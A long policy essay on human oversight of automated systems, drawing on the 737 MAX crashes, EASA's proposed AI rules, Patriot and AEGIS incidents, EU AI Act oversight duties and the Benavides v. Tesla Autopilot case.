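Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the symptoms of a faulty sensor and instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. On 10 March 2019 the fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, and the flight data suggest that the crew used the switches after the second MCAS activation. By then the stabilizer was pushing the nose down, and they had to keep pulling on the column to stay level. About half a minute before impact, the electric trim was working again, which suggests that somebody had turned the switches back on. MCAS activated five seconds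 later. All 157 people on board died, bringing the total for the two crashes to 346.

The NTSB found that the crews responded differently on the three flights, and that none of them responded as Boeing had assumed. Faced with several alerts together, neither accident crew started the right procedure at once. The rules on multiple alerts and crew errors both applied to the MAX, but the FAA had accepted evidence that included no test of the alerts together. The second crash also shows the limits of correcting a design by informing its operators, since the Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still crashed.

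### What Congress made binding

The NTSB can't order anyone to act because, as it told a Senate committee, it is not a regulatory agency. In September 2019 it made seven recommendations to the FAA. The first two were to have Boeing, and then all makers of US-certified airliners, reassess any failure for which they had assumed pilots would respond immediately and correctly, this time taking into account every alert that might accompany the failure. The third was to notify foreign regulators. The fourth and fifth were to develop reliable methods for checking assumptions about pilots and to write those methods into the rules. The last two were to set standards for displays that show pilots which problem to deal with first, and then to require such displays on airliners.

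Congress made parts of this list binding in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. Under the Act, a manufacturer that makes a significant change to an approved airliner must assess the effects of failures using realistic pilot response times. It must also tell the FAA about any system that, like MCAS, can alter the flight path without a command from the crew. The FAA had let the MAX back into service a month earlier, after Boeing changed MCAS to compare both sensors and to activate only once each time they showed too steep an angle. The FAA also required pilots to train in a simulator.

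Work on methods has been slower. Congress could order manufacturers to use realistic response times, but it couldn't provide a way to determine them. In 2002, the FAA and industry had already reported in a joint study that existing methods of assessing human error were unsatisfactory. The FAA published a new rule on safety assessments in August 2024, nearly six years after the Lion Air crash, but its main additions concern hidden equipment faults.

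Congress later weakened its rule on cockpit alerts. The 2020 Act barred the FAA from certifying any airliner after December 2022 unless its alerting system separated urgent warnings from lesser ones and helped the crew decide what to do first. As the deadline arrived, Congress exempted two versions of the MAX that lacked such a system and were still awaiting certification. In return, Boeing had to add another source of data on the wing's angle and a way for pilots to silence false stall and overspeed warnings. Airlines have three years to retrofit both to the MAX aircraft they already fly, but that period starts only when the FAA certifies the largest version.

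Boeing argued that pilots who switch between versions of the MAX are safer with the same cockpit in each. This is a reasonable human-factors argument, but a manufacturer could use it against any improvement to an old design. The underlying problem was older than the MAX. After an Air France Airbus crashed in 2009, French investigators found that a stream of failure messages had kept the crew from working out what was wrong. They asked the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) to study a dedicated warning. According to the NTSB, that recommendation was closed in February 2019, five weeks before the Ethiopian crash, with the response rated "partially adequate".

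### EASA's proposals for AI

MCAS followed fixed rules that engineers could read. Software that learns from data is harder to approve, because its behaviour depends on the data and cannot be fully derived from a written specification. On 10 November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules on the subject, NPA 2025-07. EASA drafted them in response to the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, and wants a framework to apply eventually throughout aviation.

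EASA classifies AI by how much it leaves to the person, on a scale unrelated to the driving levels. Level 1 assists a human, Level 2 acts under human oversight, and Level 3 operates with little or no human intervention in real time. The 2025 proposal covers the first two levels. In a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, EASA (2026) says that on human factors it expects a workable role for the person, with provision for training, responsibility, alerts, override and recovery. It adds that putting a human in the loop "is not enough", and suggests that authorities ask applicants whether the role they expect people to play is realistic when things go wrong, a question nobody effectively put to Boeing. In slides on the proposal, EASA also moves over-reliance on AI from the ethics requirements to those on human factors, where a test can address it.

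Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation-training trade press, quotes EASA as saying that AI in safety-related systems may not keep learning in service, and that EASA will at first restrict how critical a function AI may perform. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter limits. It insists that humans remain the only decision-makers and warns against any rule that could be read as giving AI even limited operational authority. Its position would exclude much of what EASA means by Level 2. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at a Spanish flight school, says EASA expects to approve nothing above Level 1 before 2035, which would leave time to settle the disagreement.

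None of this is binding yet. *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026) reports that public comments closed in March and that EASA had not published its responses as of September. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular areas of aviation. EASA has not finished the rules for supervised systems, but it has already taken comments on a concept paper (EASA, 2026) that extends its guidance to Level 3, including operations in which the human is remote or absent.

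### Patriot and AEGIS

Armed forces also approve equipment before use, and they control the operators much more closely than any airline does. The US Army's Patriot and the Navy's AEGIS are air-defence systems that track aircraft and missiles by radar and guide interceptors towards them. Kahn and colleagues find that the two systems have very similar functions. In both, a person can identify and engage each target, or let the system do both and step in only to stop it.

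The Army and Navy used this automation differently. Army guidance made automatic engagement the default for Patriot because a ballistic missile leaves little time to decide, and training consisted largely of drills. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify an aircraft, and a 1991 training manual warned them that the equipment for telling friend from enemy might be faulty. Kahn and colleagues describe the Army as biased towards the system and the Navy towards the human.

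People died under both approaches. In Iraq in 2003, Patriot units shot down a British Tornado, killing its two crew, and a US Navy F/A-18, killing its pilot. The study *Machine Failing* counts three friendly-fire incidents in 12 engagements, including one in which an F-16 pilot destroyed a Patriot battery whose radar had locked on to the aircraft. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) counts two incidents in 11 engagements. Hawley, an Army psychologist who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years, had warned the Army about automatic mode in 1992.

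The second shootdown happened after the Army had added a human check. Commanders had ordered units to keep their launchers on standby so that nothing could fire until someone had taken a second look. When a false missile track appeared, the officer in charge ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But the units were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for failing to abort the missile. Hawley considered this unjustified because the crews had done what the Army had trained them to do.

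On 3 July 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes, which carried the AEGIS combat system, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. The system's altitude readings correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them as if to attack. *Machine Failing* traces the mistake partly to the display, which had no indicator of whether the altitude was rising or falling. Sailors had to work that out by comparing readings during a battle. An engineer at the contractor, RCA, had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s.

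Doctrine and training therefore matter, but training could not correct the flaws in designs that the two services had already accepted. Both systems had undergone official testing. Government auditors found that AEGIS crews could guess when the test targets would come and from which direction. Exercises before the war had shown that Patriot had trouble telling friend from enemy, and nobody fixed the problem. In an earlier round of Patriot development, auditors had reported that the Army went ahead with production although tests had revealed major problems. The Army evaluated Patriot while it was waiting to use it, whereas an aviation authority doesn't need the aircraft it certifies.

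### Directive 3000.09 and certification before purchase

The Defense Department's main policy on autonomy in weapons is Directive 3000.09, reissued in January 2023. The directive calls for rigorous checks of hardware and software, and for realistic tests showing that a weapon works as expected against an enemy who adapts. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area the commander intended, it must break off or ask the operator for input before continuing, which amounts to a safe state. Trained operators must be able to understand the interface. The services must provide training and doctrine that teach the system's limits in realistic conditions, and must periodically review both. If the system changes after its operational tests, it must be tested again.

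On paper, the directive covers testing, safe states and training better than most civilian law does. Senior officials must also approve an autonomous weapon before development begins and again before the services field it. However, human-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against sudden or massed attacks are exempt from that senior review, and Patriot and AEGIS are often used in these conditions. The department can also waive the review for urgent military need, and it is responsible for enforcing the directive against itself. An earlier requirement that air-defence systems remain under "positive human control" set a discouraging precedent. In Hawley's experience, nobody defined the term clearly, and officials considered the requirement met if there was "a warm body" at the controls.

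Procurement rules could give companies a stronger reason to comply than a policy directive does, because a company that failed to comply would lose the sale. In April 2026 ARI (Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group) proposed that Congress require military AI to pass certification before the department awards a contract. Developers would have to demonstrate robustness, explainability and provision for oversight, among other things, and supply a document listing the gaps in the training data, the known ways the system fails, and the uses for which it is not certified.

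ARI also wants to give a person at least five seconds to decide before an autonomous weapon attacks. It argues that people need about three seconds to form even a minimal picture of a situation, and that extra time helps little after about seven. Commanders could waive the minimum if they notified Congress, and defensive systems that must respond without delay would be exempt.

The five-second rule is the weaker half of the proposal. The exemption would cover many of the engagements for which armies use Patriot. ARI puts the time available in the Tornado incident at less than ten seconds, while *Machine Failing* reports that the British inquiry put it at about a minute. The crew of the Vincennes had about four minutes. A five-second minimum would have changed little in the Tornado incident on either estimate, because the operators had neither good information nor a reason to doubt what they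 believed.

Certification addresses that problem more directly, but ARI wants the evidence before the contract is awarded, when a weapon designed to order doesn't yet exist. Hawley points out that designers often learn whether people can work with an automated system only by testing prototypes with expert users. Certification before award therefore suits finished products, such as a commercial AI model that the military wants to adopt. For a weapon still being designed, the buyer would have to make later payments depend on trials with real crews, held while the design could still change.

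### Delegation, cost and software updates

An authority rarely does all the checking itself. In the US system, the manufacturer and its suppliers write the safety assessments, and the FAA reviews and accepts them. The FAA also authorizes company employees to do many of the checks on its behalf. Some delegation is unavoidable because Boeing's engineers know its aircraft better than any official can. But the MAX shows what can go wrong when the company also supplies the assumptions about pilots.

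The 2020 Act addresses this weakness by barring the FAA from delegating findings about a critical design feature until the agency has itself reviewed and validated the human-factors assumptions behind them. This seems the right limit on delegation, because a manufacturer has the best data on its sensors but no special expertise in how a frightened crew behaves. The limit doesn't remove the pressure on the employees who do the delegated work. An expert panel set up by the Act reported in February 2024 that Boeing had reorganized these employees, but that managers could still retaliate against them. The panel also found that Boeing gave human factors too little weight.

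Approval requirements add fees and delay, and they also affect what companies choose to build. A new version of an old aircraft costs less to certify than a new design, and it costs airlines less if their pilots need no simulator training. The House Transportation Committee found that Boeing had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if the FAA required simulator training for the 737 MAX. The expense of strict approval undermined its purpose by giving Boeing a reason to present MCAS as a minor extension of an existing system.

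EASA tries to limit costs by asking developers for evidence in proportion to the risk. A software tool may not need qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output. This is sensible when the check is another calculation, but when a person checks by reading the tool's answer, automation bias makes the verification less independent than it looks. The rule could then exempt the tools that most need testing.

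This position is hardest to defend when systems need frequent updates. EASA would freeze the model in service and let developers change it only through controlled and documented updates. That keeps the system in use the same as the approved one and gives the authority an opportunity to require new training when the system changes. It also delays fixes. In 1991 a Patriot battery in Saudi Arabia failed to intercept a missile that killed 28 soldiers, because of a timing error that grew the longer the computer ran. *Machine Failing* reports that specialists knew about the error and had written a correction, but had given it low priority because they didn't expect crews to run the system for so long without restarting it. In a more recent example from ARI, the Pentagon's Maven software, which identifies objects in images, was trained on images of Afghanistan and proved of little use in Ukraine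 until developers added images from there.

*Machine Failing* blames accidents such as the Vincennes shootdown on a process in which the buyer fixes the requirements first and operators try the system last, when changing it costs too much. It recommends repeated small releases with users involved throughout, as the US Air Force did with planning software that it used in the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. A single approval at the end discourages this approach. An authority can avoid this problem by joining the work early, as the FAA generally does, and by agreeing in advance which changes need new trials with operators. A correction to a clock shouldn't have to wait for a full review. The 2016 extension of MCAS got only a limited review, but it needed trials with pilots facing a faulty sensor and all the resulting alarms.

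## The case for general duties filled in by technical standards: the EU AI Act

The European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), usually called the EU AI Act, sets general duties, such as a duty to make effective human oversight possible, and leaves the detail to technical standards. It has to cover robot-assisted surgery, exam marking, CV filters, credit scoring and the equipment that controls power and water supplies. Its drafters could not write a specific rule for each of these, or foresee what developers would sell next. An aviation authority, by contrast, can spend years on a new airliner because it has few to assess.

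### Why lawmakers chose general duties

According to the European Commission's *AI Act*, an official overview, existing laws gave some protection but not enough, partly because people often cannot find out why an AI system made a decision. That problem is much the same in a hospital and in a recruitment agency. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act that July, lists other risks that AI brings to any product: bias, unpredictable behaviour, poor accuracy, weak defences against attack and a lack of transparency. A single law can deal with these problems across sectors and leave product-specific dangers, such as those of scalpels and lifts, to the laws that already cover them.

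Standards are also easier to change than legislation. To amend the Act in 2026, the Commission had to make a proposal and both the Parliament and the Council had to approve it. A committee of engineers can revise a test method without changing the duties in the Act. The European Commission's *Draft Standardisation Request* (2022) included human oversight among the areas that needed standards, 18 months before lawmakers adopted the Act. Because standards are voluntary, a developer may use a better method if it can show that the method meets the duty.

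The weakness of this approach is that words such as "effective" and "appropriate" have very little definite meaning until someone specifies what they require. If the standards are late or vague, the developer decides what counts as effective or appropriate.

The duties apply to high-risk AI systems, and a system can qualify in two ways. It may be a product, or a safety component of one, that existing EU law requires an outside body to check. Or its developer may intend it for use in one of eight listed areas. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) gives the administration of justice and access to education as examples. In 2026 lawmakers narrowed the definition of a safety component to exclude AI that serves only convenience, efficiency or other purposes unrelated to safety, unless a failure would endanger someone.

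### What Article 14 requires

*Article 14*, the human oversight article in the European Commission's online edition of the amended Act, requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them while they are in use. The word "effectively" makes this a strong requirement because it describes a result. A system with a stop button does not comply if the person overseeing it cannot tell when to press it.

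Developers may meet the duty by building measures into the system, specifying measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a developer might design a program to hide its recommendation until the user has entered an opinion, or instruct a hospital to have a second doctor review every tenth case. Article 14 does not rank these options. It requires built-in measures only where they are technically feasible, and all measures must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. A developer could therefore leave much of the work to the deployer, which is hard to reconcile with HFES's view that safe oversight starts with the design.

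The developer must supply the system in a way that enables the overseer to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for malfunctions and unexpected results
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop the system with a button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state.

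Understanding the system's limits is what HFES found missing when it argued against blaming operators. Awareness of automation bias is a weaker safeguard than it appears. If Parasuraman and Manzey are right, a doctor can know about the bias and still miss what the software missed. The power to override helps only someone who has noticed a mistake and has time to act.

The words "as appropriate and proportionate" qualify all five abilities. The list describes what a person must be in a position to do, but not how often or how quickly people must succeed in practice.

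Article 14 contains only one specific requirement. If a system identifies people at a distance from biometric data such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent, trained people with the necessary authority have separately verified it. So lawmakers can write a concrete oversight rule into a general law. But EU or national lawmakers may drop this check in policing, migration, border control and asylum, where a false match can lead to someone losing their freedom, if they consider it disproportionate.

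### Testing, instructions, fail-safes and competent people

Under *Article 9* in the same edition, the developer must manage risks throughout the system's life, including those from reasonably foreseeable misuse. It must remove or reduce them through design as far as technically feasible, control those it cannot remove, and provide information and, "where appropriate", training to deployers. This partly makes up for the lack of a ranking in Article 14, because a developer that could fix a confusing screen should not rely on a warning in the manual.

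The developer must also test the system before sale against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. The developer chooses these metrics and thresholds. Testing in real-world conditions is optional.

*Article 13* requires the instructions for use to state the system's purpose, its accuracy, the known circumstances that could reduce that accuracy, the foreseeable risks, the oversight measures and the maintenance the system needs, including software updates. An operator who read them would know far more about the system than most airline pilots knew about MCAS.

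Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy and robustness, and as much resilience as possible to errors, including those that arise from the system's interaction with people. It makes fail-safes optional, since developers may achieve robustness through redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) identifies legal shortcomings in the article's robustness provisions.

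*Article 26* requires the deployer to follow the instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The authority requirement is useful because a clerk who needs a manager's permission to reject the software's ranking does not really oversee it. The deployer must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and suspend use if it has reason to think following the instructions creates a risk. But it may organize its own staff as it chooses, and the article does not limit how many systems one person may watch.

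Article 4 applies to AI of every kind. It used to require developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had AI literacy, the skills people need to make informed decisions about using AI. The 2026 amendments entered into force on 27 July, according to *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026), a notice from the law firm Lewis Silkin. They now require only measures that support the development of AI literacy, and companies need not guarantee any specific level for any individual. The Parliament and Council explained that a strict duty did not suit every company and was a particular burden on small ones.

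The change does not affect Article 26, so the designated overseer of a high-risk system still needs proper training. The change matters more for everyone else who relies on the system, such as a nurse who acts on its result.

The table compares these duties with the four HFES recommendations on operating a system safely. HFES's recommendation on liability has no counterpart in the Act, because the EU deals with compensation in a separate law on defective products.

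| HFES recommendation | Closest duties in the Act | What the Act leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| 7, testing | Article 9: the developer tests before sale against thresholds it sets | Representative operators, distraction, time to take over |
| 8, alerts | Article 14: interface tools that help people monitor the system and detect anomalies | Any express duty to alert, any time limit |
| 9, safe state | Article 14: a person can stop the system in a safe state. Article 15: fail-safe plans are optional | Automatic fallback when the system cannot perform properly |
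| 10, training | Article 9: developers train deployers where appropriate. Article 26: deployers assign trained people. Article 4: support for AI literacy | Evidence that the training works, renewal at each update |

### No pass mark for the overseer

The gap on alerts is surprising in a law that puts so much emphasis on oversight. Without an alarm, an overseer has to find anomalies through long, uneventful monitoring, which people do badly.

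The Act also sets no threshold for taking over. UN Regulation 157 gives a driver at least ten seconds, whereas a developer under the AI Act may choose two seconds or not measure time. Nor does the Act name the tests HFES recommends, in which overseers are tired, bored or busy with something else. A developer could run every test on stored data, without an operator taking part.

A strict authority could still read such a test into the Act. It could argue that an operator who stops checking after 500 correct answers is behaving foreseeably, and that oversight that fails on a quiet night shift is not effective. The developer would reply that inattention is not misuse, that staffing is the deployer's responsibility, and that Article 9 covers only risks that a developer can reasonably reduce through design or technical information. The authority has the better argument where the design encourages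 inattention, for instance by presenting a finished answer with an "accept" button beneath it. No court has decided the point, and the duties will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

### Cars, aircraft and machinery

Cars and aircraft, where researchers have studied human takeover most closely, fall outside the Act's direct duties. The Act's first annex divides EU product laws into two groups. Products covered by Section A, including medical devices, must meet the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. For products covered by Section B, including cars and civil aircraft, little applies beyond the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, some provisions on trials, and the articles that amend the sector's own laws. Under the Digital Omnibus, those sector laws are expected to incorporate corresponding requirements "in due course".

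The Act binds some sectors more firmly than others. When the Commission adopts aviation rules on AI safety components, it only has to take the Act's requirements into account, and it must not interfere with the existing approval system. Lawmakers moved machinery to Section B in 2026 on stricter terms. The Commission must add requirements to machinery law that reflect the Act's and provide a consistent level of protection. These added requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

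This division makes sense because a duty to make oversight effective would add little to a ten-second takeover rule that an approval authority already checks, and it would make manufacturers document their compliance twice. But the broader parts of Article 14, such as the requirement that overseers be able to understand the system's limits, will apply to drivers and pilots only if their own regulators adopt them. The Act also excludes AI systems used exclusively for military purposes, such as weapons.

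Medical devices are therefore among the most important safety-critical products that remain under the direct duties, though some of those duties could be limited. By 2 August 2027 the Commission must specify where it will limit the Act's requirements, possibly including Article 14, because a Section A law already provides equivalent protection. It may limit them only if the overall level of protection does not fall.

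### How a standard acquires legal effect

A European standard starts as a voluntary document. The Commission asks the European standards bodies to write it, a committee prepares a draft, and national standards bodies collect comments and vote. It becomes a harmonised standard, with legal effect under the Act, when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. If a developer follows the standard, its system is presumed to meet the duties the standard covers, and an authority that disagrees has to rebut that presumption. A developer that doesn't follow the standard has to show that its own solution meets those duties.

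The content of a standard can therefore matter more in practice than the wording of the Act. Most developers would follow the standard on oversight rather than defend a method of their own, whether it required trials with tired operators or a written oversight policy.

The draft that covers Article 14 is prEN 18229-3, the third part of a series on trustworthy AI. DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a notice from the German standards body, lists the draft's publication date as 7 August 2026 and the end of the public comment period as 7 October. According to StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework*, the draft contains terminology, concepts, requirements and guidance for human oversight. It is mainly for organizations that put AI systems on the market, in any sector. Because it is still a draft, following it gives developers no presumption of compliance.

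The drafters have gradually separated human oversight from other topics. An early plan combined it with logging and transparency. In March 2026, *AI trustworthiness framework* (ISS, 2026), an entry from Serbia's standards institute, still listed part 3 as "Transparency and human oversight". By August, oversight had its own part.

A single standard covering every sector is unlikely to set a takeover time in seconds, because a figure that suits a gas plant would not suit a CV filter. But it could specify how a developer must determine the time: who takes part in the trials, how long they have been on shift, how many faults the testers plant and what share of those faults the participants must catch. That would meet much of HFES's recommendation on testing.

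The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards that help developers comply with both the Act and a product law. Such a standard for medical devices could contain numerical requirements as specific as those for cars.

### When developers may assess themselves

Many developers can sell a high-risk system without first showing anyone their evidence. The Digital Omnibus confirms that, in the eight listed areas, only biometric systems can currently require a notified body, an outside organization officially authorized to assess products. Even a biometrics developer may assess its own system if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Developers in the other seven areas assess their own systems and keep the documents in case an authority asks for them.

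That includes companies that make AI safety components for road traffic and for the supply of electricity, gas and water. Failures in these systems could kill people, and power systems are among the fields where HFES wants Congress to ban AI that lacks safeguards. Self-assessment is much easier to defend for a program that marks exams.

Developers of Section A products follow the assessment procedure in the product's own law, and the assessment must also cover the AI Act's requirements. Some product laws let a manufacturer avoid an outside assessment if it has applied harmonised standards. If the product contains high-risk AI, the manufacturer must also have applied harmonised standards, or common specifications under the Act, that cover all the requirements for high-risk systems. Until a standard or specification on oversight exists, those manufacturers need a notified body. Citing a weak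 oversight standard could therefore reduce scrutiny, because it would help manufacturers avoid the outside assessment that might have caught the weakness.

Self-assessment has some of the advantages of delegation in aviation. The developer knows the system best, and there are not enough qualified outsiders to examine every CV filter. But self-assessment lacks the limit that the US Congress put on delegation after the 737 MAX crashes. Nobody outside the company has to review its assumptions about operators before the system is sold.

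### One diagnostic program and its file

Suppose a company develops software that examines head scans in emergency departments, marks suspected bleeding in the brain and moves those scans to the top of the radiologist's list. EU medical-device law generally requires a notified body to assess software that informs a diagnosis, so the company cannot approve the program alone. This requirement also makes the program a high-risk AI system under the AI Act.

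The risk file under Article 9 would start with the obvious danger that the software misses a bleed while the patient waits at the bottom of the list. It should also cover the foreseeable risk that radiologists may come to read unflagged scans later and less carefully. The company sets its thresholds before testing, and might require the software to find 95% of bleeds in scans from hospitals that supplied none of the training data. At that rate, in a department that sees 200 patients with bleeds a year, radiologists would have to identify about ten of them without the software's help.

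For Article 14, the company would file the design of the interface and its reasons for it. The screen might outline each suspected bleed so that the radiologist can check it, warn when a patient's movement has blurred the image, and show how long each unflagged scan has been waiting. A switch would turn the ranking off. In the safe state, the screen lists scans in order of arrival and displays a clear notice that the software is not working. Without the notice, doctors might believe that the software had examined the scans and found nothing. The Act does not expressly require the program to enter this state by itself, but a sensible developer would make it do so.

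The instructions under Article 13 would give the 95% figure, explain how the company measured it, and identify patients for whom the software performs worse, perhaps children. They would also describe the hospital's role in oversight, such as having a radiologist read every scan in full within an hour. For Article 15, the company would add test results for blurred and incomplete scans and for attempts to interfere with the software.

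The hospital needs its own evidence: training records, proof that a radiologist may overrule the ranking without asking anyone, and logs showing whether radiologists ever do. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a privacy professionals' association, observes that teams tend to point to an organizational chart and assume this is enough. A chart can identify the overseer but does not show whether that person has time to look at the scans.

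The oversight could fail even if all these documents were in order. A trial would be much better evidence. Radiologists would work a normal shift with the software, and testers would add scans with bleeds that the software had missed. The company would then compare how many of these bleeds radiologists found with and without the software. Prescribing software did badly in a comparison of this kind. The Act does not expressly require the trial, but a good notified body would ask why the company had not run one.

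### Turning Article 14 into checks

In *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act*, Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues (2025) break the Act's duties into smaller requirements and match each with ways an assessor can check it. They distinguish controls, which examine processes, documents and safeguards, from tests, which measure how a system behaves.

They list seven checks for human oversight, all of them controls rather than tests. In four of them, an assessor confirms that a person can take control, that operators can supervise and intervene, that the organization has defined its oversight arrangements, and that the system keeps an audit trail. The other three cover users' consent, preferences and ability to opt out, which have little to do with the abilities in Article 14. Five of the seven checks for technical robustness are tests, including stress tests and simulated attacks,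 but the check on transferring control to a human after a failure is a control.

An assessor who used this list would measure how the software performs under pressure but would not have to measure how the person does. Buscemi and colleagues do not present the list as exhaustive, and an assessor could check whether operators are able to intervene by watching them try. But the list also allows the assessor to look only at the override button and the job description, which is easier.

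Checklists have a similar weakness even where testing is normal. *Article 15*, from the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS, includes yes-or-no checks such as whether the developer has completed and recorded robustness tests. A yes shows that the tests took place, but the results may have been poor.

The emphasis on procedure comes partly from the Act itself. *From Legal Text to AI-specific Risk Sources* (Schnitzer, Auer and colleagues, 2026) divides Articles 9 to 15 into 87 requirements. Four raters with backgrounds in AI engineering and research sorted these into requirements that directly address a source of AI risk, those that require a process and those that require a document. Only a minority directly addressed a risk. The paper excludes sentences that use "may" because they grant permission and impose no obligation, so the sentence on fail-safe plans would not count as a requirement.

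All eight researchers list an affiliation with Siemens, a manufacturer with an interest in how such rules develop, although anyone can repeat their count. A count can also mislead, because one duty to make oversight effective may matter more than 20 duties to keep records. Procedure is still useful, because an engineer who has to write down how an operator will notice a failure may discover that the operator can't notice it, and investigators need the records after an accident.

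Still, following procedure is weak evidence of ability, as Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS showed. In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) distinguish people whose contribution a system needs before it can produce a decision from people who can correct a system that would otherwise run without them. A compulsory signature makes someone part of the decision process, even if they sign routinely. On their account, legal oversight requires a person who is prepared and able to intervene effectively, and holding a position that allows intervention is not enough.

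The radiologist reading head scans may have both roles, because the hospital needs a signature on each report and also expects the radiologist to notice when the software is failing. Baum and Laux treat such double roles as a design problem. A radiologist who already relies on the software's markings to read a scan is badly placed to judge the software. One remedy is to have someone else review a sample of the scans without the markings.

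General duties may adapt less well to new technology than their supporters hope. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that the Act assumes systems with clear boundaries and fairly stable risks, whereas an AI agent plans and carries out long series of actions. They think the oversight provisions poorly suit systems that developers intend to work largely without people, and point out that many agents may not count as high-risk. They also warn that developers' wide discretion and industry's part in writing standards could weaken the rules.

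Industry influence also shapes other approaches. Carmakers, for example, helped draft the Chinese standard on driver assistance. But a car regulation sets a published number that safety groups can challenge. Under the AI Act, a company that makes safety components for a power grid can choose how to measure oversight, set its own pass mark and assess itself against it. Outsiders may not learn what it chose until something has gone wrong.

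## The case for making developers liable

Supporters of developer liability argue that developers know more than operators about how a system can fail. A driver may watch a car steer correctly for months without learning which junction it will handle wrongly. The developer has the test results, the list of known faults and often a record of how each customer uses the system. HFES objects to blaming operators for the same reason. On this view, a developer should pay for an accident it could have foreseen and prevented by changing the design.

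Liability can also cover hazards that no rule addresses. Regulators could limit how long a driver may look away because they already knew that drivers do so, but they can't set a limit for a danger nobody has described yet. A court can instead decide whether the product was reasonably safe for the way people foreseeably used it. The US Congress preserved this kind of liability for cars, so a manufacturer that meets federal safety standards can generally still be held liable under state law.

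Supporters also point to the harm to bystanders. A pedestrian hit by a partly automated car never read the manual, accepted the terms of use or enjoyed the convenience. The driver may have too little money or insurance to pay for a lifetime of care. All of these arguments came up in *Benavides v. Tesla*, the Miami case over Autopilot.

### The crash on Card Sound Road

On the night of 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Tesla Model S on Card Sound Road, a mostly unlit two-lane road near his home in Key Largo, Florida. He had switched on Autopilot, a Level 2 system. Its cruise control would not exceed 45 mph on that kind of road, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62 mph while the car kept steering. Judge Beth Bloom, who heard the case in the federal trial court for southern Florida, set out these facts in the *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions*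 (2025), which decided which claims could go to a jury.

McGee dropped his phone and reached down for it. The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The Tesla went straight through and struck a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, which hit two people standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

The car had detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, the Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it neither sounded an alarm nor braked. About 66 seconds before the crash, the display had shown McGee a message that cruise control would not brake while he was overriding it. The next alert, also only visual, came 1.65 seconds before impact, when Autopilot switched off without giving a reason. The average driver in the studies that Liang and colleagues reviewed needed about a second more than that to take over, and McGee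 was looking at the floor.

The driver didn't deny his part in the crash. He told the emergency operator, "I dropped my phone," and later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers that distance in about 11 seconds. He also knew that he was responsible for stopping at the sign.

In the three months McGee had owned the car, Autopilot had locked him out 23 times for inattention. He often pulled over, shifted into Park and back into Drive, and resumed using Autopilot. On the final trip, he had already received one lockout and five audible warnings.

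These lockouts are evidence against both parties. McGee had ignored many warnings. Tesla had recorded his misuse but had neither given him further training nor significantly restricted his use of the system. A binding rule might not have worked much better, since a driver can end the lockout in UN Regulation 171 by switching the car off and on, which takes hardly more effort than what McGee did. A jury can find such a lockout inadequate even if a regulator has accepted it.

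### Two tests for a defective design

The plaintiffs relied on strict product liability. Under Florida law, they had to prove that the car was defective or unreasonably dangerous and that this caused the injuries, but not that Tesla had been careless. Florida courts use two tests for a defective design, and a plaintiff may rely on either or both.

Under the consumer-expectations test, a product is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when used as intended or in a reasonably foreseeable way. Foreseeable misuse therefore counts, and it is highly foreseeable that a driver will pick up a phone. A company's public statements also matter because they affect what people expect. NHTSA had found the name "Autopilot" misleading, and Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had declared cars using it safer than human drivers. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany,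 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. If the same share holds across hundreds of thousands of owners, many people believe this.

Under the risk-utility test, the claimant must show that a reasonable alternative design would have reduced or avoided the foreseeable risks, and that leaving it out made the product not reasonably safe. This test suits human oversight better than the consumer-expectations test does. Few buyers have a firm expectation of how a car should check their attention, but an engineer can compare a steering-wheel sensor with a camera. Neither test requires the safest possible product. Jurors in Florida must also consider the state of technical knowledge when the product was made, so they should not judge a 2019 car by 2025 technology.

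The claimants argued that the Model S lacked three features. In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) described how common each was in 2019.

| Missing feature | What it might have done | Cars that had it in 2019, according to Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on where Autopilot works, known as geofencing | Kept Autopilot off on Card Sound Road | One, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving |
| Camera-based driver monitoring | Noticed that McGee was not watching the road | Four |
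| Automatic braking for hazards outside the lane | Stopped or slowed the car before it hit the Tahoe | None |

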